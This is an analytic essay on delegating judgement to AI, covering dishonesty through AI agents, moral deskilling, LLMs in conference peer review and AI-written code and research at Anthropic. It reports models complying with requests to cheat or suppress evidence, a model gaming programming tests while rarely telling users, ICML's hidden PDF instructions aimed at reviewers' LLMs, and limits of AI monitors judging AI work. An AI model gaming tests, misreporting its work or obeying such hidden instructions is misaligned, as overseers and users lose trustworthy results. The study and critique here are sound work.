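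Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this effect in a game where group members must put enough money into a shared pot to avoid a likely loss for everyone. A selfish player in that game risks her own money too, whereas the die-roll task offers a safe profit to anyone willing to lie.

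The models in the 2025 paper are now old, and nobody appears to have published a test of the same requests on the latest ones. Related tests suggest that models differ greatly. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive told an AI agent to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime, ten times for each model. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice but refused to suppress the evidence, so a model that won't hide a violent crime may still agree to inflate an expense claim.

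*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests more recent models on a different question, whether they cheat when nobody has asked them to. The models got programming tasks they couldn't complete honestly, because a test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those. All three had rejected every shortcut when asked about written dilemmas, so a company can't learn much about a model's honesty by asking it what it would do.

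Some evidence suggests that a model's honesty depends on how it works through a request. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that several open-weight models, which anyone can download, became more honest in moral dilemmas when they reasoned before answering.

### From one dishonest act to a change of character

Random assignment makes the first experiment good evidence that the method of delegating changes what people do at that moment, but the experiment isn't evidence that they become less honest afterwards. In the tax experiment, each participant declared her own income and wrote instructions for a person and a machine, in random order. The researchers found no sign that the order mattered, which is weak evidence that delegating doesn't make people less honest afterwards, at least within a few minutes.

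Researchers could test for lasting change directly and fairly cheaply. One group would delegate its reports every week for several months while another reported for itself, and then everyone would report for themselves. If delegation weakens honesty in general, the first group should then lie more than the second.

The experiments also can't show how people behave when they have professional duties. An accountant who hides a client's income can lose her licence, and her colleagues may find out. That should make her more careful than an anonymous participant with 25 cents to gain. But she may also have far more money at stake and a boss who wants a particular answer. To find out, researchers would have to study accountants as they work with their usual software.

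### Vallor's argument that moral skill needs practice

In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that technology could make people worse at moral decisions. She applied the idea of deskilling to moral skills, borrowing it from sociologists who had studied how automation devalued the skills of machinists and artisans while creating a need for new skills in engineering and office work.

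Her argument relies on an old view, associated with Aristotle, that people become fair, brave or patient by practising. They learn to handle a grieving relative or a frightened colleague by trying, seeing how others react and doing it a little better next time, rather than from a rule book. Vallor argued that people need such skills to develop practical wisdom or a good character, and that they may never acquire them, or may lose them, if machines take over the occasions for practice. Her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. If a son leaves most of his father's care to a robot, for instance, his father may be well looked after, but the son gets less practice in patience.

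Vallor did not think this decline was inevitable. She thought technology could also help people regain moral skills or develop better ones, but that the market and cultural forces of the time favoured decline. Her later paper *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* claims that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's own moral and intellectual growth. This seems too strict, because taken literally it would rule out a program that only saves a clerk an hour of filing.

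Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, compares moral skill to flying. Pilots leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot and handle take-offs and landings themselves, where they most need their skill. Most people can likewise avoid lying and stealing without much thought, but they need practice for hard cases, such as resisting pressure to do something wrong.

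Green argues that the die-roll experiments are poor evidence for Vallor's claim. Reporting a number honestly takes no skill, and 95% of people did it when they reported the number themselves. Those who cheated through the dial presumably knew how to be honest but found the temptation harder to resist. Moral deskilling would mean that someone wanted to do the right thing but could no longer work out what it was.

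Nobody has measured such a loss of moral skill, and it would be harder to measure than a loss of technical skill. Doctors have the adenoma detection rate, but there is no agreed score for how fairly someone judges a dispute. People also get moral practice from their families and friends, which might make up for what they lose at work. Researchers could randomly assign trainee social workers to handle difficult cases for a year with or without an LLM's recommendations, then give both groups new cases without it. Experienced social workers could rate the trainees' decisions and reasons without knowing who had used the LLM. The trainees would need a similar assessment at the start, so that the researchers could tell whether they had lost a skill or never had it.

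### Managers and practical wisdom

Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues make a related argument about managers in a 2026 paper for the *Academy of Management Review*, a theory journal. They use *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, to describe what managers learn from experience, reflection and dealing with people. The University of Bath summarises the argument in *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026).

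Lindebaum and colleagues expect managers to lose this wisdom mainly when they are short of time and use an LLM as a shortcut. A manager with two quarrelling employees might ask the LLM for a solution instead of talking to both of them. She may get reasonable advice, but she won't learn why they quarrelled or be better prepared for the next dispute.

They also think an LLM can improve a manager's judgement if she uses it to challenge her own reasoning. They expect this mostly when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. An AI system often can't explain its answer properly, so a manager who must defend the decision has to work out the missing reasons herself.

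The weak point is that she has to notice when reasons are missing, and the trial in Pakistan found that even trained doctors can miss errors in an LLM's advice. What managers have to justify probably matters too, as it did for Skitka's students.

In *On the Dangers of Large-Language Model Mediated Learning for Human Capital*, Lindebaum disclosed that he owns the registered trademark "AI-free scholarship". His declared position in this debate is another reason to want somebody else to test his argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

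A related experiment gives the claim about accountability some support. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI advice was wrong. People with the advice almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them follow the advice less and decline more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

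Paying people to be accurate is different from making them explain themselves, and these experiments did not follow anyone long enough to show whether their judgement improved. A proper test would give managers an LLM for several months, vary both their time pressure and whether they had to justify their decisions, and then have them handle new cases without the LLM. If Lindebaum and colleagues are right, the managers who had to justify their decisions should improve and the rushed ones should get worse. If both groups just did what they had learned from the LLM, the theory would need revising.

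## Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Scientists who review papers for machine-learning conferences have to give written reasons for their verdicts, and many have more papers than they can comfortably read. Lindebaum and colleagues think these two conditions decide how well managers use an LLM.

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers as a journal would. Each paper usually goes to three or four other researchers, who read it, write about its strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions and give it a score. After the authors reply, a more senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Acceptance can change a researcher's career, and the authors don't know who is judging them, so they have to trust that somebody competent read the paper.

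The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of experienced reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Some of the growth may come from authors who let an AI system write papers with little supervision. Submissions to the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence doubled in one year to more than 30,000, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). AAAI had to recruit over 28,000 people to judge them, nearly three times as many as the year before. ICML requires one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer. In 2026 the 17,310 reviewers for its main track wrote about 90,800 reviews, or roughly five each, on top of their own research.

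### ICML's two policies

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. Some senior researchers told the organisers of the next conference that such bans were unrealistic. Others warned that reviewers who hand the work to an LLM write worse reviews and lose the trust of authors. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisers' survey of past reviewers. Only 74 of the 500 people asked about a complete ban replied. About 40% of those who replied strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred allowing LLMs. ICML therefore adopted two policies for 2026 and matched papers with reviewers by policy.

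The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage, except for accidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text. It forbade what ICML called "delegation of judgement and critique", which included asking the LLM for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or a summary. In ICML's example of good practice, the reviewer reads the paper herself and asks the LLM to explain difficult mathematics. She then writes down the strengths, the weaknesses and her overall judgement without the LLM, and uses it again only to improve the wording. Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews.

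This is close to the distinction between doing a task and judging the result. The line is sensible but hard to keep to. A reviewer who asks an LLM to explain a proof may learn from the answer that a step is missing, and she can hardly leave that out of her review. The policy didn't mention checking a paper for technical errors, and 41% of the permissive-policy reviewers who later answered a survey said they had used an LLM to do this.

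Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, but those who also served as reviewers then had to be willing to follow it themselves. Authors insisted on it for 29% of main-track papers. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy.

### What the experiment measured

Authors had allowed the permissive policy for 16,877 papers. Kim and colleagues, working with the organisers, randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the ban and left the rest where they were.

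| Outcome | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence of reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Reviews were only 7% longer under the permissive policy, and the other differences were trivial. Area chairs rated those reviews slightly higher, but adjusting for length removed about half of the advantage. There is reason to suspect the higher ratings, because an earlier experiment found that people rate a review more highly when useless text is added to it.

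The researchers also randomised 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either policy, and looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The two groups' scores for the same paper differed by 0.002 points on average, and the area chairs' ratings of their reviews hardly differed.

The researchers randomised the policy, and many reviewers didn't follow the one they got, so the results don't establish that delegating to an LLM makes no difference. In an anonymous survey answered by 1,486 reviewers and chairs after the review process ended, 165 of the 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used an LLM anyway. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use. For example, 24% had asked for ideas for feedback or questions, 16% had let the LLM draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had asked it for strengths or weaknesses.

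Letting an LLM judge a paper might change a review considerably even if the policy on LLM use barely changes the average review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers who do this score a paper half a point higher, and that 30% do it under the permissive policy and 20% under the ban. Average scores under the two policies would then differ by only 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 points. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.067 to 0.071 in the comparison of reviews of the same paper.

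Both policies also forbade delegation, so the experiment couldn't measure its effects. That would require asking one group of reviewers to let the LLM judge the papers. And equal acceptance rates don't mean that the same papers got in, since two groups of reviewers could each accept 27% of papers but choose mostly different ones.

The experiment answered the organisers' own question, finding that allowing limited use of LLMs did no visible harm to scores or decisions and brought no great benefit. The policies did affect reviewers' behaviour, so the result isn't just due to reviewers ignoring them. In a sample of reviews by the randomised reviewers, AI-detection software classed 48% of those written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those written under the permissive policy.

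That 48% also suggests that the survey understates how many people broke the ban. The detector makes mistakes, but reviewers had reasons not to confess, even anonymously, and the researchers had excluded everyone ICML had already caught. ICML's top-rated reviewers were also overrepresented among respondents.

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use of LLMs often blamed the number of papers they had to review, or said they didn't know where the limits were. Reviewers get little reward for a careful review, like the worker in Huang and colleagues' model who stops checking because it isn't worth the effort. Yet 84% of the reviewers who used an LLM said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. Their answers are weak evidence of what they did, since the pilots who shut down a working engine also described a careful standard afterwards. One reviewer admitted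 to not feeling like the full owner of the review.

### The 497 rejected papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML tried to catch reviewers who broke the ban. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF where an LLM would read them but a person would not see them. The instructions told the LLM to include two particular phrases in the review, picked at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM and copied its answer, both phrases would probably appear in the review.

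The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. Of these reviewers, 398 were the nominated author of a submission, and ICML rejected their 497 papers. It deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews.

The penalty seems a fair way to treat most of the reviewers themselves. ICML had not imposed the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy, and it had warned that a violation could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own papers. The evidence was also strong. The organisers calculated a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review, and somebody checked each flagged review by hand in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text. ICML said it was not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. A penalty for bad reviewing would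 need to consider quality, but these reviewers were punished for breaking a promise that authors relied on, which applied however good their reviews were.

Their co-authors have a better complaint, because a doctoral student could lose a place at the conference when a colleague broke a rule while reviewing somebody else's paper. The co-authors had some say in nominating the reviewer, but they couldn't supervise his reviewing, and ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. The rejection also had nothing to do with the paper's quality.

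The penalty was uneven as well. A reviewer with three papers could lose all three, while the 108 who weren't the nominated reviewer of an active submission lost none this way. The same phrases turned up in nearly 1,000 (about 2.9%) of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action over them. Some of those reviewers may only have asked for help with wording in a conversation where they had already uploaded the paper, which was allowed. Others presumably let the LLM write the review, which the permissive policy also forbade.

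About 63% of reviewers worked under the ban, and if 22.5% of those whom ICML didn't catch had used an LLM, it caught fewer than one in five offenders. The trap worked best on people who copied and pasted. A reviewer who let an LLM form the judgement and then rewrote it in her own words could avoid detection, although she had delegated the most important part of the review. Catching only some offenders isn't unfair to those who are caught, but it limits what the penalty can achieve, especially as the method was public for almost the whole review period and is easy to get round.

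Some survey respondents suggested banning offenders from reviewing or submitting for several years. That would be fairer than rejecting papers already under review, because the ban would fall mainly on the person who broke the rule, and future co-authors could take it into account before working with that person.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) took a different approach in 2026, allowing reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and holding them responsible for any false claims or invented references that resulted. ICLR makes its reviews public, so outsiders could examine them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), published by the company behind the detector Pangram, reports the detector's results for the whole conference. Pangram classed 15,899 of 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated.

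Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, but ordinary false alarms probably don't explain the figure. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, says that audits of the detector reported a false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean fewer than 76 mistakes if every ICLR review had been human-written. A bigger problem is that "AI-generated" may include human-written reviews polished by an LLM, which five detectors frequently classed as AI-written in a test cited by Kim and colleagues. Some of the 21% may therefore come from reviewers who formed their own opinion and let an LLM write it up.

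Several groups of researchers have used these labels to compare the two kinds of review. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-written reviews gave scores 10% higher than the human ones, but its abstract gives the difference as a full point. Neither figure matches the paper's averages of 4.43 for AI-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones, which differ by 0.30 points, or about 7%.

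LLMs that review papers without a person give much higher scores than human reviewers do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents reviewed 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers. A GPT model gave an average score of 7.3 and a Claude model 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. The AI-written reviews that people actually submitted averaged only 4.43. Many of these people had probably set the score themselves or told the LLM to be harsh, so they seem to have kept more control over the verdict than over the writing.

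Research on earlier conferences supports this. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzes more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers who had help from an LLM scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on ICLR's ten-point scale than other reviewers did, but were no more lenient towards strong papers. When the researchers had GPT-4o write reviews alone, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. Such similar scores are useless for choosing between papers, so the human's contribution was essential at that time, though GPT-4o is now an old model and a newer one might discriminate better.

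Abdulhai and colleagues also found that human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results. Many scientists would like reviewers to care more about reproducibility, so this isn't obviously a decline. But nobody at ICLR decided to give clarity less weight. If reviewers let an LLM choose what to comment on, the conference's criteria can change without anyone discussing whether they should.

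### Predicting the final decision

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well human and AI scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Scores unrelated to the decision would give 0.5, and scores that always ranked accepted papers above rejected ones would give 1. Across 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710.

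This result suggests that the human scores contained more information, but the comparison favours them. Area chairs use reviewers' scores to make decisions, so the scores partly predict an outcome they helped to cause. This applies to the AI-written reviews too, because reviewers submitted them as their own. But an average ICLR paper had about four reviews, and most reviews were not AI-generated, so the human average would usually combine more reviews. That makes it steadier and gives it more influence on the decision. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews they recognised as AI-written. Acceptance is only a rough guide to whether a paper is good.

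### Raising a score by changing the wording

Authors can also take advantage of an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM each of their 60 papers with an AI-written review and asked it to rewrite the paper. They ran no new experiments, and nobody checked the changes. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. AI reviewers then scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The gain appeared with different prompts and models. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious words ("may", "suggests") and more emphatic ones ("strong", "robust").

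Clearer writing could justify some of the increase, but the researchers reject this explanation because the more substantial changes were mostly invented interpretations that the results didn't support. It would help to have human reviewers score both versions too, because people can also fall for confident prose. Still, authors have to guess what three human reviewers will like, whereas they can test a paper on a widely available LLM before submitting it. If every author did this, none would gain an advantage, and the papers would sound more alike.

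### One reviewer many times over

A conference asks several people to review a paper because each may notice something different. Suppose a paper has a flaw that any one reviewer has a 50% chance of missing. If three reviewers work independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same LLM, and it also has a 50% chance of missing the flaw, all three will miss it one time in two. The conference loses the benefit of having three reviewers, even though the LLM is no worse than any one of them.

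Human reviewers aren't fully independent, because they have read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews are by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then calculating a similarity score for each pair, with 1 as the maximum. Human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81, and reviews by their AI agents averaged 0.88. The difference was larger for reviews of different papers, which should have less in common. Human reviews averaged 0.47, Claude's 0.55 and GPT's 0.65. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of papers, while no similar stock phrase appeared in even 1% of human reviews.

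In reviews actually submitted to ICLR, the difference was much smaller, at 0.486 for AI-generated reviews of different papers and 0.467 for all the others. Perhaps reviewers used different models and prompts, or edited the output. The other reviews also included some that people had written with help from an LLM, which would narrow the gap. So the worst of this uniformity is a forecast of what would happen if conferences automated reviewing, and only a small part of it had appeared by 2026.

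The forecast is plausible, and it resembles what happened with Horizon, where one software fault could affect many branches at once. Human reviewers are biased too, but in different ways, so their biases partly cancel out when an area chair reads several reviews. An unusual paper that one conference rejects may find a more sympathetic reviewer at the next. If every conference relied on the same model, the paper would get much the same answer everywhere.

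Shared errors have one advantage, since whoever finds one can correct it for every paper at once. But finding them can be hard because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, there is no agreed measure of how good a paper is. Organisers could discover that a model overlooks a certain kind of statistical mistake, because they can check for the mistake, but it would be much harder to tell whether it undervalues original ideas.

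### How good were the human reviews?

All these comparisons treat human reviewing as the standard, but it was never very reliable. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge experiments at NeurIPS in which different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kim and colleagues cite another experiment, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. GPT-4 could find certain flaws of this kind. Authors may therefore lose less than they think when a reviewer delegates to an LLM.

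AAAI tried to improve on this with an LLM at its 2026 conference. Biswas and colleagues built a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. The finished review contained no score or recommendation. AAAI labelled it as an AI review and placed it beside at least two human reviews, without replacing any human reviewers.

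Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2), followed by raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 47% agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find.

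This is better evidence for AI reviewing than anything from ICLR, but it has weaknesses. People chose whether to respond and knew which review came from the AI system, and the team that built the system ran the survey. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, but a human reviewer may have just recommended rejecting their paper, while the AI review only offered comments. Authors also supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so any resentment they felt would have lowered the average for human reviews more.

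The results don't contradict Baumann and colleagues, who object to letting an LLM make judgements that affect acceptance. AAAI delegated very little. It added an AI review that is good at checking equations and left the verdict to people, only 14% of whom said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. This keeps the old standard as long as the human reviewers still read the paper. If they come to assume that the AI review has dealt with the technical errors, one AI system will be the only check for those errors across all 22,977 papers.

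NeurIPS has designed an experiment for 2026 that could show whether this happens. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without an LLM, with one they can use freely, or with one that gives structured help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Area chairs can misjudge quality, though, as their apparent preference for longer reviews at ICML suggests. A conference could get a firmer answer by planting errors in papers, giving the papers to reviewers with and without an AI review, and counting the errors each group reports, including those the AI review missed. Biswas and colleagues have already planted errors in published papers to test their system, which found many more of them than a plain LLM did.

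## Code and research written by AI inside AI companies

Software companies have their own form of peer review. An engineer who wants to change a program submits the new code, and a second engineer reads the changed lines. She may ask questions or send the change back. Once she approves it, the company merges it into the version that everyone works from. Automated tests usually run too, but they only catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for.

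This practice, called code review, also keeps people informed about the program. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that engineers at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than they expected and spread a lot of knowledge. When a reviewed change breaks something a year later, at least two people once understood it, but possibly nobody did if an AI system wrote it and a busy engineer approved it after a glance.

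### How much Anthropic hands over to Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. For the 80% figure, Anthropic counted lines merged into production that it could trace to Claude. Company leaders who also count scripts and experimental code put the share at 90% or more.

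The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

Companies that don't develop leading AI models have reported much lower shares. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code. Fortune also cites a study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that programmers in the United States put on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Google says that AI now generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. These figures come from different times and count different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

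Anthropic has also handed over some of its research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without any human. "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

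Neither figure shows that Anthropic's standards fell. An engineer who directs Claude and then reads every line has delegated the typing but still judges the code. An engineer who approves the code unread has delegated in the strong sense, yet the 80% counts code from both. Likewise, a level 4 supervisor might study the results for a day or for a minute.

### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Whether standards fell depends on how good the work is, and much of Anthropic's evidence on that comes from Claude. A Claude model judges whether each coding session succeeded, meaning that the AI clearly did what the user wanted without correction. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic also had its models rate the work behind the 26% figure, using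 Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

If Claude misunderstands how some piece of software handles dates, one copy may write faulty code and a second copy, acting as judge, may approve it because it has the same misunderstanding. This can happen even if the judge has no bias towards high marks. A rising success rate could then mean either that the code has improved or that its remaining faults are ones the judge can't recognise.

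Anthropic checked for bias in one of these judges. Its researchers picked 129 moments in real sessions when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. They gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and prompted them for the next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 64% of the time. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't simply favour models. However, the session record showed only the results of the human's choice, so the judge had to estimate what the model's suggestion would have led to.

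Anthropic ran the automated code reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This test is better than one that relies on Claude's opinion, because the incidents were already known to have happened. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human review. It would still have missed the other two thirds, and it may do worse on code that Claude wrote, because the author and the reviewer are more likely to share a misunderstanding.

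Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a general argument that some checks need outside information. Suppose two runs of an AI system leave the same record, but the system stuck to its authorised goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record has to give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. More monitors reading the same record would make the same mistake.

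A reference to a real paper and an invented one can look equally complete, and the only way to tell them apart is to search for the paper. According to one audit, about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist. With code, a reviewing model can run the tests, which brings in some outside information. But if the code and the tests both depend on the same misreading of the customer's request, the tests will pass, and somebody has to ask the customer what they meant.

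The proof only rules out certainty, so a monitor that is right 99% of the time may still be well worth having. Human reviewers can't offer certainty either. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, which gives its engineers the same reason to skim as the worker in Huang and colleagues' model. Another employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single remark, but it describes the loss of understanding that code review is supposed to prevent.

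### More changes and few more releases

Evidence from other programmers seems more reassuring at first. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers whose change requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline with AI. The share of requests that their colleagues merged stayed flat, and so did the share of merged changes that were later undone. If AI had filled the requests with obviously broken code, reviewers would probably have rejected more of them, or users would have complained until somebody removed the code.

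If the revert rate stays flat while a team merges more changes, the number of reverts still rises. A team that used to merge 100 changes a month and undo two would now merge 209 and undo about four. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra changes are worth and how much harm each fault does before somebody finds it.

The bigger problem is that engineers revert only the faults they notice. Suppose four in every hundred changes used to be faulty, and engineers noticed and reverted half of them. If six in every hundred are now faulty but engineers notice only a third, perhaps because each reviewer has twice as much to read, they still revert two, but the number of faulty changes left in the program has doubled from two to four. Engineers also often fix a fault with a further change instead of reverting the first one, and a security hole can sit in a program for years before an attacker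 finds it.

The flat merge rate is similarly ambiguous. Reviewers may have found the new requests as good as the old ones, or they may approve about the same share of whatever arrives. A company could learn more by picking some merged changes at random, having experienced engineers spend a full day reviewing each, and comparing the faults they find with those in changes made before the company used AI. It could also ask whoever approved a change to explain it without AI help.

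In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

A gap of this kind would appear even if people kept to their standards, because writing code is only part of producing software, so the gap doesn't show that most of the extra code is worthless. Suppose writing code takes up a third of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while design, review and testing take as long as before. The release then takes about 79% of the original time, so a team can produce about 27% more releases in the same period. Anthropic makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole.

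On this reading, the slow parts include the people who decide whether software is good enough to release. A company under pressure to turn 180% more code into 180% more products could do so by skipping their review. The flat download figures are a reason not to, since users don't seem to want much more software than they already had.

### Learning to program with an assistant

If AI writes most of the code, people need to understand it well enough to catch mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether programmers who use AI acquire this skill. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not the library (a package of ready-made code) that the tasks required. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone on the library they had just used.

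Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The difference was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance, so they had learned less without clearly saving time.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. People scored badly if they had it write all the code, began with a few questions and gradually handed over everything, or kept asking it to fix their errors. Those who scored well used it to understand the work. Some asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Others asked for an explanation along with the code, or had it generate the code and then asked it questions until they understood.

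The researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, so the better scores may partly reflect people who were keener to learn. The group for each way of using it was also very small. The quiz came straight after a short task, and a programmer who spends months with a library might eventually learn it either way. Still, a company could easily ask its junior programmers to explain their code before it is merged and see whether that helps.

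*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a paper from April 2026, reports a similar effect outside programming. In randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension, people performed better while they had AI. Once the researchers took it away, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked without it throughout. The effect appeared after about ten minutes of AI use.

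The people in these experiments had hardly had time to lose a skill, so they probably gave up because they had come to expect quick answers. The experiments were too short to show whether this effect lasts, and it may wear off as quickly as it appeared. It would matter most in code review, where the hardest faults take patience to find and a tired reviewer can always approve the change instead of continuing to look.

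### Research that nobody can score automatically

AI systems now do well at research with a fixed measure of success. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

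In a more open-ended project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that companies sell.

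In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues removed the scoring rules and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' findings and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

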